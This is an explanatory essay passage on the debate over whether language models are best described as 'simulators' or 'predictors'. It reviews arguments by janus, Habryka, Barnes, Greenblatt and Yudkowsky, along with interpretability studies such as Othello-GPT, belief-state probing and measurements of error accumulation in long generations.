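The writer nostalgebraist, who had long experience with GPT models, made the fullest case for having a name. The essay had seemed obvious to them on first reading. But before it appeared, they had to work out a new argument each time someone described GPT as an agent trying to maximize something, or treated its immediate answer to a test question as the basic thing it does. Afterward, they could answer all such claims by saying that the speaker wasn't thinking of GPT as a simulator.

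Their review also contains some evidence against the name's usefulness. People regularly agreed with nostalgebraist's remark and voted it up, and then they or others went on making the same mistakes. This puzzled nostalgebraist, who compared it to a trade that makes money every time but that nobody else thinks to copy. One explanation is that the remark is too general. People can learn from it that something is wrong with their picture of GPT, but they have to work out what. "You are treating one prompt's result as the model's limit" would be a more useful correction.

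Responding to Habryka, Zack M. Davis agreed that language models are predictors and probably don't work by stepping a simulation forward in time. He said that perhaps janus should have picked a term other than "simulator", and he thought the essay's argument would survive if a meaningless label replaced the word. For Davis, the important discovery was that the most impressive AI systems since Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had started out as something outside the book's categories.

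Davis described training in terms of ordinary statistics, as adjusting the network to lower the log loss, much as a statistician adjusts a curve to pass closer to a set of points. Surprisingly, fitting a curve to the internet copies a good deal of the intelligence recorded there. He also wanted to reserve "simulacrum" for characters such as the assistant that ChatGPT presents to its users, so that people wouldn't confuse the character with the network.

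Habryka said he was happy to speak of a "prediction objective", but thought most of janus's sentences would stop making sense without the idea of simulation. Replacing "simulate" with "predict" works better than he suggests for the claims about behavior. "GPT can simulate agents with any goal" becomes "GPT can predict the text of agents with any goal", and the argument for it is unchanged. The replacement works less well for the passages about laws of physics and the evolution of a state, which rely on an analogy that "predictor" doesn't supply. Another reader counted 47 uses of the word "physics" in the essay, only the first few of which make clear that it is a metaphor.

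janus's own verdict, in a later review of *Simulators*, was that it mostly says obvious and uncontroversial things. They thought it had helped by pointing these out to people who hadn't noticed them and by supplying words to people who had trouble expressing them. They accepted, in a way, the complaint that it said only obvious things, and took the many readers who found it illuminating as a sign that it had conveyed something. They also described the boundaries they had drawn between concepts as somewhat arbitrary and premature, a consequence of having to write them down. That is a much smaller claim than having found the "true name" of what GPT represents.

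### Shanahan's change of vocabulary, and other terms

In the same month as Barnes's post, the cognitive scientist Murray Shanahan recommended the language of prediction for a different reason. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) worried that people were starting to see the systems as human, and advised them to keep reminding themselves what a language model does. According to Shanahan, someone who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking the model which words are most likely to come next, given the statistics of public text, rather than asking about history. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to that question.

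Shanahan compared this with "Twinkle twinkle", which calls for "little star", and with a sentence about Frodo Baggins returning to the Shire. One completion is a fact about the world, one is a fact about a novel, and one is part of a rhyme. People care about the difference, but the model performs the same operation each time. He concluded that a bare language model doesn't really know or believe anything, though he accepted that saying it does can be harmless shorthand, like saying that a phone thinks it is in the car park.

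Five months later, Shanahan and his coauthors on the role-play paper adopted janus's terms. They still defined the underlying system as a conditional probability distribution over the next token, but they had found that more precise substitutes for words like "knows" and "thinks" often make prose clumsy and hard to follow. By describing a role, a writer can use ordinary words for beliefs and desires when discussing the character without applying them to the model.

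They then noticed that "role-play" wrongly suggests an actor who has studied a part in advance. They preferred to compare a chatbot to a performer in improvised theater, and to speak of a "superposition of simulacra" that the conversation gradually narrows. "Superposition" comes from quantum physics, but they defined it as a distribution over possible simulacra, like the one in the table of the two authors. They also defined "simulator" more exactly than janus had, as the base model together with the sampling loop and a suitable user interface, which makes a simulator equivalent to a predictor plus a loop by definition. They advised switching freely between metaphors and not relying on any single one.

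One of their examples is a chatbot whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup. Asked who the champions are, it says France, who won in 2018. They explain this as the chatbot playing a knowledgeable assistant from the standpoint of 2018. The predictor account explains the answer using only the fact that the training text names France. The role-play account relies on the same fact to determine which year's standpoint to choose, so the metaphor adds a step to the explanation. The metaphor is more useful for explaining why the chatbot sounds confident, since the character it plays would normally know the answer.

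*Conditioning Predictive Models*, a 2023 series of posts on how to use language models safely, chose "predictor" over "simulator". One of its writers commented on Greenblatt's post that objections like his were among the reasons. When asked whether the series belonged under LessWrong's "Simulator Theory" heading, the same writer said yes, because the two sides were discussing the same thing and disagreed only about terminology, but suggested renaming the heading "Predictor Theory" or "Predictive Models".

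Neither word has replaced the other. Some writers on LessWrong still treat "simulator" as one idealized type of AI, and test their ideas about it by observing how models behave. "Predictor" has critics too. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that the phrase describes how companies train a network and is a poor guide to what happens inside it. The essay compares training to evolution, which shaped human brains without making people think about evolution's goals. A model working on a math problem need not be doing anything like checking which token usually follows which. People may picture a table of word frequencies when they hear "predictor" or a miniature world when they hear "simulator", but they would need to examine the network to find out whether either picture is right.

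## December 2022 to April 2023: whether the network runs the processes it portrays

A flight simulator calculates the forces on an aircraft many times a second and moves the aircraft accordingly. Someone who hears that a language model is a simulator may expect something similar inside the network, such as a working model of the writer or the scene that the network moves forward in time to work out the next word. Critics objected that nothing like this seems to happen. Defenders of the framing mostly replied that janus had never claimed it did.

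A commenter on Habryka's review proposed two terms to distinguish the claims. A behavioral simulation reproduces the outputs of a process by any internal means, while a procedural simulation reproduces the steps that produce those outputs.

Suppose a prompt shows a computer terminal in which someone has asked for the prime factors of 8,051. A real machine might try one prime after another until it finds that 8,051 is 83 × 97. A language model that prints 83 and 97 has simulated the terminal behaviorally, but it has simulated it procedurally only if the network also tried the primes in turn. The network might instead have memorized the answer from a table in its training text, or used the fact that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7).

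The commenter thought that base models clearly simulate behaviorally when they work well, and suspected that they don't simulate procedurally.

### An experiment nobody ran

In December 2022, Barnes responded to people who expected that a language model with perfect predictive accuracy would reveal facts nobody had written down. She gave the example of an experiment so expensive that nobody is likely to have run it.

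Suppose a prompt reads like the results section of a drug trial that followed 200,000 people for thirty years, and it stops just before the main numerical result. A network that simulated the world would simulate the trial and output its result. But if no such trial took place, a document like this could be in the training data only if someone made it up, perhaps for a novel or a statistics exercise. A good predictor should therefore output the kind of number that people make up.

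Knowing more medicine would not help. Even if one in 1,000 documents that begin this way reported a real trial, a model that could work out the true result should still spread 99.9 percent of its probability over the figures the other authors would invent.

Barnes argued that a prompt has a well-defined correct continuation only if that exact sequence of tokens was in the training data. The log loss is an average over positions in that data, so a prompt that never occurs there contributes nothing to it. Two models could make the same predictions for every token in the training data, make completely different ones about the drug trial, and have the same loss. Barnes considered defining the correct continuation as what would have followed if the prompt had been in the training data, but noted that this need not give the real outcome.

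Taken literally, her point applies to almost every prompt, since few long passages occur twice. This is usually harmless. If a prompt asks for the sum of two large numbers that nobody has added in print, the true answer is also the one a careful person would write. In the drug trial, the two answers differ, and the word "simulator" encourages people to expect the true one.

A commenter on janus's essay had seen people suggest asking a model for the text of 2030's most cited paper on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The commenter pointed out that a correct answer would require emulating a good part of the world for about six years. Barnes's argument raises another problem, since a document dated 2030 would be fiction if it appeared in text collected years earlier.

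janus had criticized a similar plan, which was to ask a model for a solution to alignment from 2,000 years in the future. Their objection was that a finished article probably doesn't present its ideas in an order that would let a model of limited power work out a hard problem as it writes.

### Passwords and falling glasses

Barnes also described people who thought they could have a model emulate a terminal on a computer and read whatever they wanted, instead of using the model to help them break into that computer.

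This isn't absurd for everyday commands, because the training data contain many records of terminal sessions, and a model can learn what usually appears after a request to list the files in a folder. But if a password consists of twelve characters drawn at random from the 94 on a standard keyboard, there are about 5 × 10²³ possibilities, and a model that has never seen the password can do no better than treat them all as equally likely. The one the program draws will look like a password but will almost certainly be wrong. To do better, a model would have to reconstruct the particular machine and its history from a prompt that contains almost no information about either.

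Barnes didn't rule out that a model could someday supply passwords, or all the weights of another model. But she guessed that other transformative things would already have happened by then, so the case wasn't worth planning around.

She had the same opinion of people who reasoned about current models as if they simulated physics. Such a person might predict how a model will continue "The glass fell off the table and" by thinking about glass, height and flooring. But people usually write about a falling glass because it broke. A model that accurately predicts such sentences would therefore give breaking a higher probability than it has when real glasses fall, and this would be correct for its training objective.

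Nobody in the dispute defended a full physical simulation. In a footnote, janus remarked that people can't compute alternate universes from the known laws of physics because the state of the world is far too large. Habryka granted that a model could reach a perfect loss by perfectly simulating the Earth, including the creation of its own training data, but he said that this would take an enormous amount of computation and that nothing close to it was happening inside GPT-4. They disagreed over the narrower question of whether the essay implies that a network contains a running model of a person's mind.

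### Two readings of one essay

Taken at face value, some of janus's wording implies that the network runs the processes it portrays. The essay uses Wikipedia's definition of a simulation, "the imitation of the operation of a real-world process or system over time". janus liked the word "simulator" partly because it suggests "a model of real processes which can be used to run virtual processes". They also wrote that training gives models a direct incentive to "reverse-engineer the (semantic) physics of the training distribution".

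Other passages count against this. "Whole brain emulation is not necessary to construct convincing and useful virtual humans", janus wrote, and suggested that traces of behavior such as text might be enough. They called the resulting simulations "behavioral", in quotation marks. They also thought a simulation could leave most of a scene blank until the text needed it. This is hard to reconcile with a procedural simulation, which would need many of the missing details to calculate its next step.

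Steiner told Habryka that the correct reading treats generating text as a simulation whose state is the text itself, with the network supplying the rule for getting from one state to the next. The mistaken reading, he said, is that the network holds a representation of the physical state of the Earth and moves it forward in time to predict the next token.

He also separated a correct reading from a mistaken reading of the statement that GPT can simulate many different people. On the correct reading, the network's rule can keep up the style of many different people over long passages, much as one law of gravitation allows many different orbits. The mistake is to imagine that the network contains a conscious person and turns that person's thoughts into words.

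Collman, too, thought the simulation took place in the growing text, and that computing a single token was "highly unlikely to be a simulation". He preferred "GPT is a simulator" to "GPT is a simulation" because the network corresponds to the laws of physics, not to the events they govern.

In a standard transformer, the text is the whole state. The network computes numbers, called activations, as it processes each token, and a program usually saves these to avoid repeating the work. But anyone with the weights and the text could compute them again. If a character is hiding a key, any record the network has of this can be rebuilt from the text.

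Habryka replied that he had understood "physics" in this general sense and still disagreed. He thought it unlikely that the way a transformer produces tokens closely resembles the way a brain moves forward in time. Collman answered that nobody was claiming such a resemblance. By then they seem to have agreed about the network and disagreed only about what the essay says.

The defenders have the better case on that question. The essay says almost nothing about how a network computes a token, and janus later wrote that readers who found controversial claims in it had mostly misunderstood it. But Collman admitted that the word "simulation" can confuse readers, who can't tell whether it refers to the output or to the structure that produces it. Some later supporters of the framing did make the stronger claim, called the "simulator hypothesis", that a model trained hard enough to predict text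 will simulate the causal processes that created the text.

Another commenter defended the word by distinguishing simulation from emulation. Most government weather services divide the atmosphere into many cells and calculate how each affects its neighbors, which the commenter called emulation. DeepMind's GraphCast learns from past weather to predict later weather without those calculations, which the commenter called simulation. By these definitions, janus's claim that language models are simulators means that they work like GraphCast.

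The comparison is good, but the vocabulary is unlikely to help. The commenter acknowledged that people commonly call the cell-by-cell calculation a simulation too, so most readers would draw the wrong conclusion from the word.

### Why predicting a text can be harder than writing it

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, LessWrong founder Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) gave an argument that bears on the procedural reading, though he didn't mention janus's essay. He imagined a list somewhere on the internet in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. Whoever compiled the list could choose 83 and 97, multiply them, and print 8,051 first. A model predicting the line from left to right gets 8,051 and has to find the factors.

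To factor a number this small, a model would need to try at most 23 primes. Yudkowsky noted that GPT obviously won't succeed with primes of any significant size. In either case, the compiler never factored anything, so a model can't find the factors just by repeating the compiler's steps in order.

He made the same point with hashes. A hash function converts text into a short string of characters, and is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. A person can quickly hash a word and then print the hash before the word. To predict the word, a model would have to reverse the hash. A program that only had to invent realistic pairs could start with the word, as the person did. This is one reason he considered GPT's task much harder than that of a generative adversarial network, which only has to produce convincing examples of its own.

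Several of his other examples concern people. Someone can make a mistake without understanding it, but an observer needs to know a good deal about that person to predict exactly which mistake they will make. An observer who plays that person on stage and makes the same mistakes isn't necessarily as prone to error.

Yudkowsky also imagined someone inventing the nonsense sentence "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". Saying "mongo" takes no effort, but a mind that gave it a 20 percent chance in advance, after reading the speaker's social media history, would have done something far more difficult. He said GPT models were not yet at this level.

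The argument most directly relevant to procedural simulation is about time. Some of the text in the training data took people hours or days to write. A transformer makes each prediction by applying a fixed number of layers in sequence. Yudkowsky estimated that GPT-4 has 200 steps "or however many layers it's got". An hour of drafting and rethinking doesn't fit into so few steps, so the network must predict the finished sentence through a much shorter process than the writer's. A model can get around this limit only by writing out intermediate work as text, which puts the steps in the rollout, where Steiner and Collman locate the simulation.

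*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* ends with the claim that GPT models are "not Imitators, nor Simulators, but Predictors". Some readers thought this went beyond the post's argument. One commenter objected that the post shows only that the training task is prediction, while its title is about what the trained models are. The commenter added that if the last line was meant to oppose janus's essay, the post should have cited that essay.

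Another commenter disputed the claim that predicting internet text is harder than being a human. The commenter argued that part of what brains do is predict sensory input, and that doing this perfectly would require understanding everything that can be understood about the observable world. On this view, the important differences between people and GPT are the data they predict and the structure of the system making the predictions.

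Yudkowsky replied that he had been answering a narrower argument, that a model trained to imitate human text can't acquire abilities that people lack. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* does refute that argument, by showing that training still rewards improvement after a model has reached human ability. janus had already made a similar point. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* later argued, much as the commenter had, that if an AI is a predictor of tokens, then at the same level of description a person is a predictor of sense data.

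Yudkowsky's examples count heavily against the idea that a network predicts a writer by repeating the writer's steps, but they leave open whether the network represents anything about the writer or the world. On this question, a comment on his post cited the good regulator theorem from control theory, which holds, roughly, that a good controller of a system must contain a model of it. The commenter concluded informally that people can predict things without simulating them, but that more detailed predictions require the predictor to contain more that corresponds to the thing it predicts.

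### Habryka on ordinary problem-solving

In his review, which probably dates from January 2024, Habryka called Yudkowsky's post the best statement of what was wrong with janus's essay. He defined a simulator as something that learns how a system changes from one moment to the next and applies that rule repeatedly until it reaches the time of interest. He expected some simulation to occur inside GPT-4 but thought much of its work was "straightforward problem-solving".

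His examples included hashes, complicated arithmetic and difficult geography questions. He argued that the hash task is practically impossible for anyone who thinks by simulating the writer, because the writer started with the original word and only reversed the order of the word and its hash when pasting them in.

The hash example doesn't show much about mechanism, though. Cryptographers design hash functions so that nobody can do much better than guess an input, hash it and compare the result. A random string of eight lowercase letters has about 209 billion possibilities. Problem-solving helps no more than simulation here, and a real model will fail unless it has stored the string with its hash.

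Geography is a better example. Suppose a quiz has a question about which of two obscure towns is farther north. The person who wrote the answer may have looked at an atlas. The network can't look at one, so it must get the answer from facts in its weights. It can give the same answer as the writer through entirely different steps.

Habryka also pointed out that people don't play characters by simulation alone. An actor in a historical film thinks about the period and notices which scenes will be hard to play. If the character has to solve a problem, the actor may solve it with their own knowledge and then work out how the character could have found the solution. He expected language models to rely even more on this kind of thinking, since their strengths and weaknesses differ so much from a person's.

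This argument rested on plausibility, since Habryka hadn't examined a network's internals. The experiments that come closest to doing so use small networks and artificial data, for which researchers know exactly what process produced each token.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT model on records of the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change color. A disc can change color several times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show what the board looks like.

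The network, which they called Othello-GPT, took only lists of moves as input. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square except the four that are filled at the start, and nothing in the input specified that the squares formed a grid. The researchers trained one version on championship games, of which they had about 140,000, and another on 20 million games made of random legal moves.

The researchers first checked whether the move to which the network gave the highest probability was legal. That move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time for the version trained on random games, 5.17 percent for the version trained on championship games, and 93.29 percent for an untrained network. To test whether the network had memorized games, they trained another version on data that excluded every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only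 0.02 percent.

This is a lenient test of whether a network keeps track of the board, because a position may have ten legal moves and the network passes by producing any one of them.

Li and colleagues therefore examined the network with probes. A probe is a second, much smaller model trained to work out some fact from the first network's activations. These probes classified each square as empty, black or white. A linear probe can only add up the activations with different weights, while a nonlinear probe can combine them in more complicated ways. The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer. Calling every square empty would be wrong about 47 percent of the time.

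| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained row is a necessary baseline because even random activations preserve some information about the moves, which a probe can use. Training accounts for the difference between 25.4 and 1.7 percent.

### From reading the board to changing it

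A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the board, but not that the network uses it to choose a move. Similarly, a visitor could learn the date from a calendar on an office wall even if nobody who works there looks at it.

To find out, Li and colleagues changed the activations while the network was running. They picked one square, such as E6 with a white disc, and adjusted the activations until the probe's output for that square changed to black. Then they let the network finish its prediction. If the network relied on this information, its predicted moves should fit the altered board.

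They did this for 1,000 positions that can occur in play and 1,000 that cannot. For a board with N legal moves, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted as errors any illegal moves on that list and any legal moves missing from it. Before the change, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors against the altered boards in the first group and 2.59 in the second. Afterward, the averages were 0.12 and 0.06.

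These figures are very low. Each illegal move on the list takes the place of a legal one, so errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means that at least 94 percent of the positions had none. The positions that cannot occur in play are especially good evidence, since the network can't have learned the right moves for them from any game.

However, changing a single layer was not always enough. In one case the researchers describe, they altered the representation of a disc at one layer, but the next layer restored the original. The change lasted only when they repeated it at each remaining layer. The other activations evidently still contained enough information about the real game to correct the altered square.

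Othello-GPT is evidence against the view that next-token prediction yields only surface statistics about which tokens tend to follow which. The network derived the state of a board it had never seen and used it. The program that generated the random games found the legal moves for the current board and picked one. The network appears to represent the same board when working out the same set of moves, and to that extent it partly resembles the process that produced its data.

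But Othello-GPT probably doesn't replay the game to work out the board. A program that updates the board one move at a time needs forty updates in a row to reach the position after forty moves. Othello-GPT has eight layers, and the activations at each layer can draw only on the layers below. Forty sequential updates would fit only if a layer could handle several moves at once, and then the network would no longer be updating the board one move at a time. So it computes the position in fewer sequential steps than the game had moves.

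Consistent with this, Li and colleagues also found that moderately powerful probes were most accurate for squares that had been in their present state for some time, but not too long. The probes were less accurate just after a disc had changed color. A program that updated an exact board after every move would have no such lag.

The result also provides no evidence about simulated minds, because the random games had no players whose thinking the network could have copied. Li and colleagues also trained a version on championship games, which did have such players, and measured which squares influenced each version's predicted moves. In the random-game version, these were almost always the squares that made the move legal, but in the championship version many other squares mattered too. This suggests that the championship version had picked up features of the board that matter to strong players,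 but not that it weighed them as a player does.

### What a failed probe can mean

Because the linear probes failed, Li and colleagues concluded that the board representation was essentially nonlinear. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) studies the version of the same network trained on random games and reports linear representations.

Suppose a network records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move. To find a disc's color, a probe must combine this with whose turn it is, because "mine" means black when black is to move and white when white is to move. No weighted sum of the two facts gives the right color in all four cases, so a linear probe trained to detect "mine" and "theirs" would succeed where one trained to detect black and white would fail. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researcher chose categories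 the network doesn't use.

The same applies to the search for a simulated author. If a probe for some human trait fails, the network may still represent the author in another way.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that the models learned the layout of the board, with accuracies of up to 99 percent in a test that used no labeled examples, and that different models learned very similar features. They regard this as considerably stronger evidence than the earlier work. The replication makes it less likely that the first result depended on one particular network. However, Othello has complete rules and 60 possible tokens, and a list of moves determines the board exactly, whereas a page of prose leaves most facts about its author and setting undetermined.

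### Belief states

A network that predicts text has to deal with this uncertainty. The interview with two possible authors shows how, if we add a 10 percent chance after each answer that A and B swap places. As before, A answers "yes" with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.1, and A is 90 percent likely to give the first answer.

A program that writes such interviews needs to remember only one thing, which is who is speaking. Someone who sees only the answers and wants to predict the next one has to keep a probability. If the first answer is "no", the probability that A gave it is 0.667, as before. Allowing for a swap, the probability that A will give the next answer is

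0.667 × 0.9 + 0.333 × 0.1 = 0.633

After a second "no", it falls to 0.322. Different sequences of answers generally lead to different numbers. The writer's program is always in one of two states, A or B, but an ideal predictor may have to distinguish an unlimited number of states. Each of the predictor's states, called a belief state, is a set of probabilities for the hidden state of the process, given everything observed so far. Prediction is more demanding than generation here, even though the data contain no primes or hashes.

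*Simulators* predates any test of whether transformers learn belief states. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports such a test. Its more complex example is a process called Mess3, in which a hidden state takes one of three values and produces the tokens the network receives. A belief about three possibilities consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. For Mess3, the points an ideal predictor can reach form a fractal, a pattern whose parts resemble the whole on a smaller scale.

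The researchers trained a transformer on tokens from this process. For every input and position, they recorded the activations in the residual stream, the set of numbers that each layer receives and adds to. They then looked for a linear map from these activations to points in the triangle. The result closely resembled the predicted fractal. They also found that representing the belief states was associated with a lower loss.

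Predicting a fractal is much more specific than predicting that the network contains some information about the process, so the match is good evidence that the network represents an ideal observer's uncertainty. Such a network tracks all three possibilities and changes their weights as tokens arrive, rather than following a single imagined course of events as a flight simulator does. This is closer to Greenblatt's description, in which a model's output reflects a distribution over everyone who might have written the text.

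The researchers concluded that transformers trained on data with a hidden structure will learn to represent the geometry of these beliefs. That is a broad claim to base on small artificial processes. A linear match also shows only that the beliefs can be recovered from the activations. Showing that the network's predictions depend on them would require altering them and checking whether the predictions change, as Li and colleagues did with the board.

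Both lines of research relied on knowing the hidden process. Li and colleagues could label every square correctly, and anyone who knows the rules of Mess3 can calculate what an ideal observer should believe. Researchers have no comparable knowledge of the process behind a novelist's or an angry customer's writing. They could train a probe to detect whether a passage's writer is angry, because people can label passages for anger. But there is no record of the steps by which an angry customer chose each word, so researchers have nothing to compare the network's steps with.

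## February 2023: why good prediction does not guarantee faithful generation

In December 2022, Barnes had the impression that janus expected a simulation to stay reasonably accurate over many steps. She expected current models to stray fairly quickly if they kept writing with no new text from outside, because their errors would accumulate until the text no longer resembled anything they had learned to predict. Two months later, in *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame*, Greenblatt supported this kind of doubt by arguing that a model can predict very well and still generate text that would never occur in its training data. He also objected to talk of simulating a single character.

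### Failures that cost almost nothing in training

Greenblatt imagined adding a new token to a language model's vocabulary, one that never occurs in the training text. The altered model gives this token a probability of 1 percent at every step until it appears, and 100 percent afterward. On real text, the only effect is to take 1 percent of the probability from the other tokens, which raises the log loss by −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats (natural-log units) per token. But a rollout of 1,000 tokens will contain the new token with probability 1 − 0.99^1000, or about 0.99996, and from then on the model only repeats it. Developers could replace the repetition with any other behavior without changing the loss, because the training text never contains the token.

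He also described a case in which the loss need not rise at all. Suppose every document opens with 30 tokens that are a hash of the next 30, which are random. A model can generate something that looks like a hash, but it can't find 30 tokens that match, because that would require reversing the hash. Checking whether the two halves match is easy, however. A model able to check would find a match in every training document and a mismatch in practically every document it generates, and the loss depends only on what it does after a match.

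Both examples show behavior that is compatible with a low loss, but they don't show whether training tends to produce it. Training neither penalizes nor rewards strange behavior after a mismatch. Greenblatt doubted that reasoning from first principles would reveal much about behavior that the loss doesn't determine. He thought people would have to consider the network's design and the training procedure, and that experiments would be interesting.

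Greenblatt conceded that the problem disappears for a perfect predictor, whose rollouts must have exactly the same distribution as the training data. But he expected every language model that people will care about to be imperfect. janus had written of an incentive to run simulations "whose dynamical evolution is indistinguishable from that of training samples", and Greenblatt thought his examples contradicted at least the spirit of this claim. The incentive exists, but it can be tiny even where the resulting error is large.

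### A six-digit code

A more ordinary document can have the same problem. Suppose the training data include many invoices, each 1,000 tokens long. Every invoice contains a six-digit code that a company's computer calculates from the other entries, using a method that the model can't carry out. The model's best prediction is to treat all one million codes as equally likely, which costs it

ln 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8 nats

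per invoice, or only 0.014 nats per token on average. If the model loses 2 nats per token on the rest of the invoice, the code adds about 0.7 percent to the total. Developers who watch the average loss would hardly notice it. Yet only one in a million generated invoices will have the right code.

Pinsker's inequality shows why the average is so uninformative here. Let K be the model's excess loss over a whole document, compared with a perfect predictor. The probability of any event in the model's rollouts then differs from its probability in real documents by at most √(K/2). For the invoices, K is 13.8 and the bound is about 2.6, which guarantees nothing, since probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Guaranteeing a difference of at most 10 percentage points would require K to be at most 0.02, or 0.00002 nats per token, and the code alone adds nearly 700 times that limit on K.

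The model's probabilities correctly reflect that it can't predict the code, so it isn't overconfident. The false statement appears when the program draws one code and prints it. Training also discourages the model from writing "code unknown" instead. Real invoices never have that phrase in the code's place, so a model that gave it half the probability would increase its loss by ln 2, or 0.69 nats, on every invoice.

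### What a wrong token does to the rest of the text

Once the program has drawn a code, the code becomes part of the text the model must continue. If the invoice repeats the code on the payment slip at the bottom, the model should copy the wrong code with near certainty, because the two codes match in real invoices.

Other errors can lead to new ones. Suppose the model adds up a column of prices incorrectly. The invoice now looks like the work of a careless clerk, so a good predictor should assign a higher probability to further mistakes, as it should after twenty careless chess moves. Such text appeared in the training data only when a person had actually been careless, but in a rollout the model's own error also raises that probability.

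In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether earlier errors make later ones more likely. They gave chat models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best of the first group tested, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs.

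Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it had, so carrying a wrong total forward could not alone explain the decline. To find the cause, they wrote the earlier answers themselves and varied the share that were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as this share rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but they too got worse when the history contained errors.

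The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before they answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models do far more additions in a single turn. GPT-5 managed 2,176 with at least 80 percent accuracy and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432, while large models that answered immediately managed only a few. The difficulty of each step also matters. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models accurately kept a counter that went up by one each turn where they had failed to keep the running total.

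Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models are continuing their context in the most likely way, as next-token training taught them to. If so, the models make more and more errors partly because they are succeeding at the kind of prediction janus described, and continuing as a bad calculator would. But they still fail to simulate the competent calculator that the user asked for.

### Measurements of long rollouts

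Greenblatt said the gap between prediction and generation was blatant in practice. He had often seen models get stuck repeating themselves, although he wasn't confident he was interpreting this correctly. He also expected, again without much confidence, that rollouts longer than a few thousand tokens would often remain easy to distinguish from human text until "the singularity".

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured the gap in base models with between 410 million and 72 billion parameters. They prompted each model with the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, a story or a programming solution, and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 1,024 tokens for each kind of text. At every step they recorded the entropy, which is the model's expected loss on the next token it samples. If the continuations resembled human text, the entropy would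 stay close to the model's loss on human text at the same position.

The loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, but the entropy of the rollouts kept rising. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had found a similar rise in GPT-2, so the problem is older than the simulator framing.

On Wikipedia passages and stories, the entropy rose about as fast in large models as in small ones. Cao and colleagues fitted curves to the results and found that the error shrinks roughly as a power of model size, with an exponent close to zero. With an exponent of −0.10, cutting the error tenfold would take ten billion times as much training data. For code the exponent was around −0.3, so about 2,000 times as much would be enough. They suggest that human language has an endless supply of rare words and ideas. A model that has seen something only once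 may produce it and then continue badly, and more training data adds examples of the old rare items but also introduces new ones.

This supports Greenblatt's claim that a gap exists, but he noticed repetitive text, which has low entropy, whereas these rollouts became harder to predict on average. Collman had proposed checking whether long rollouts drift toward easily predicted text. The average drift is away from such text, which is consistent with accumulating errors but not with models steering toward easy text. However, an average can't rule out that some rollouts get stuck in loops.

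G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, offer a partial explanation for loops. They added a single token to a fixed text and measured how the entropy H of the next prediction changed. If S is the log loss on the added token, the results roughly fit

change in H / H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β

where a is positive and β is close to zero for a base model. A surprising token makes the model less certain about the next one, and an unsurprising token makes it more certain. If the program draws tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities, S equals H on average and the effects cancel. Programs often use a lower "temperature", a setting that favors probable tokens. S is then usually below H, so the model becomes more and more certain, which can end in repetition.

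By this formula, entropy should stay level at the normal temperature, and G. and Lindsey found that it roughly did in 20 continuations by the base version of Llama-3.1-70B. But Cao and colleagues found that entropy rose, and their result deserves more weight because it rests on 5,000 rollouts for each kind of text and several model families.

Chatbots can still write long, coherent answers. Cao and colleagues found that lowering the temperature or training a model to follow instructions reduces entropy but increases loss on human text. These methods gain coherence by giving up some of the variety in human writing, so a chatbot's fluent ten-page answer is poor evidence that a base model's rollouts match its training data.

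### Models that recognize their own text

Barnes gave another reason why a rollout might go wrong. Future models would probably be able to detect when a text was a language model's output, and they might then imitate older models whose output was in their training data. Suppose a model's story contains a few stilted phrases common in chatbot writing. A good predictor might treat these as evidence that a chatbot wrote the story and make the rest of it more stilted. Barnes noted that it isn't clear what the correct continuation would be.

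The evidence that base models can recognize their own output is weak. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) reports that the Llama 3 base model could barely, if at all, distinguish its own output from human writing, while the chat version could. G. and Lindsey compared versions of OLMo-3 32B from successive stages of training. The base version was no more certain when reading its own text than when reading other models' text. A difference appeared after training on example conversations, but only for text in the assistant's part of the conversation. Among chat models, the difference was close to zero at 2 billion parameters and between 0.1 and 0.4 nats per token at 70 billion.

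Even chat models may not recognize their own writing as such. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) showed the chat version of Llama-3.1-70B several kinds of one-sentence news summaries, about 30 of each, and asked whether it had written them. It gave a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and close to zero for those written by people. But it gave similarly high probabilities for the base model's summaries. It also gave a high probability for summaries it had written as a librarian (0.89) but not for those it had written as a pirate (0.05). The model seems to recognize a writing style that it associates with the assistant, regardless of who produced the text.

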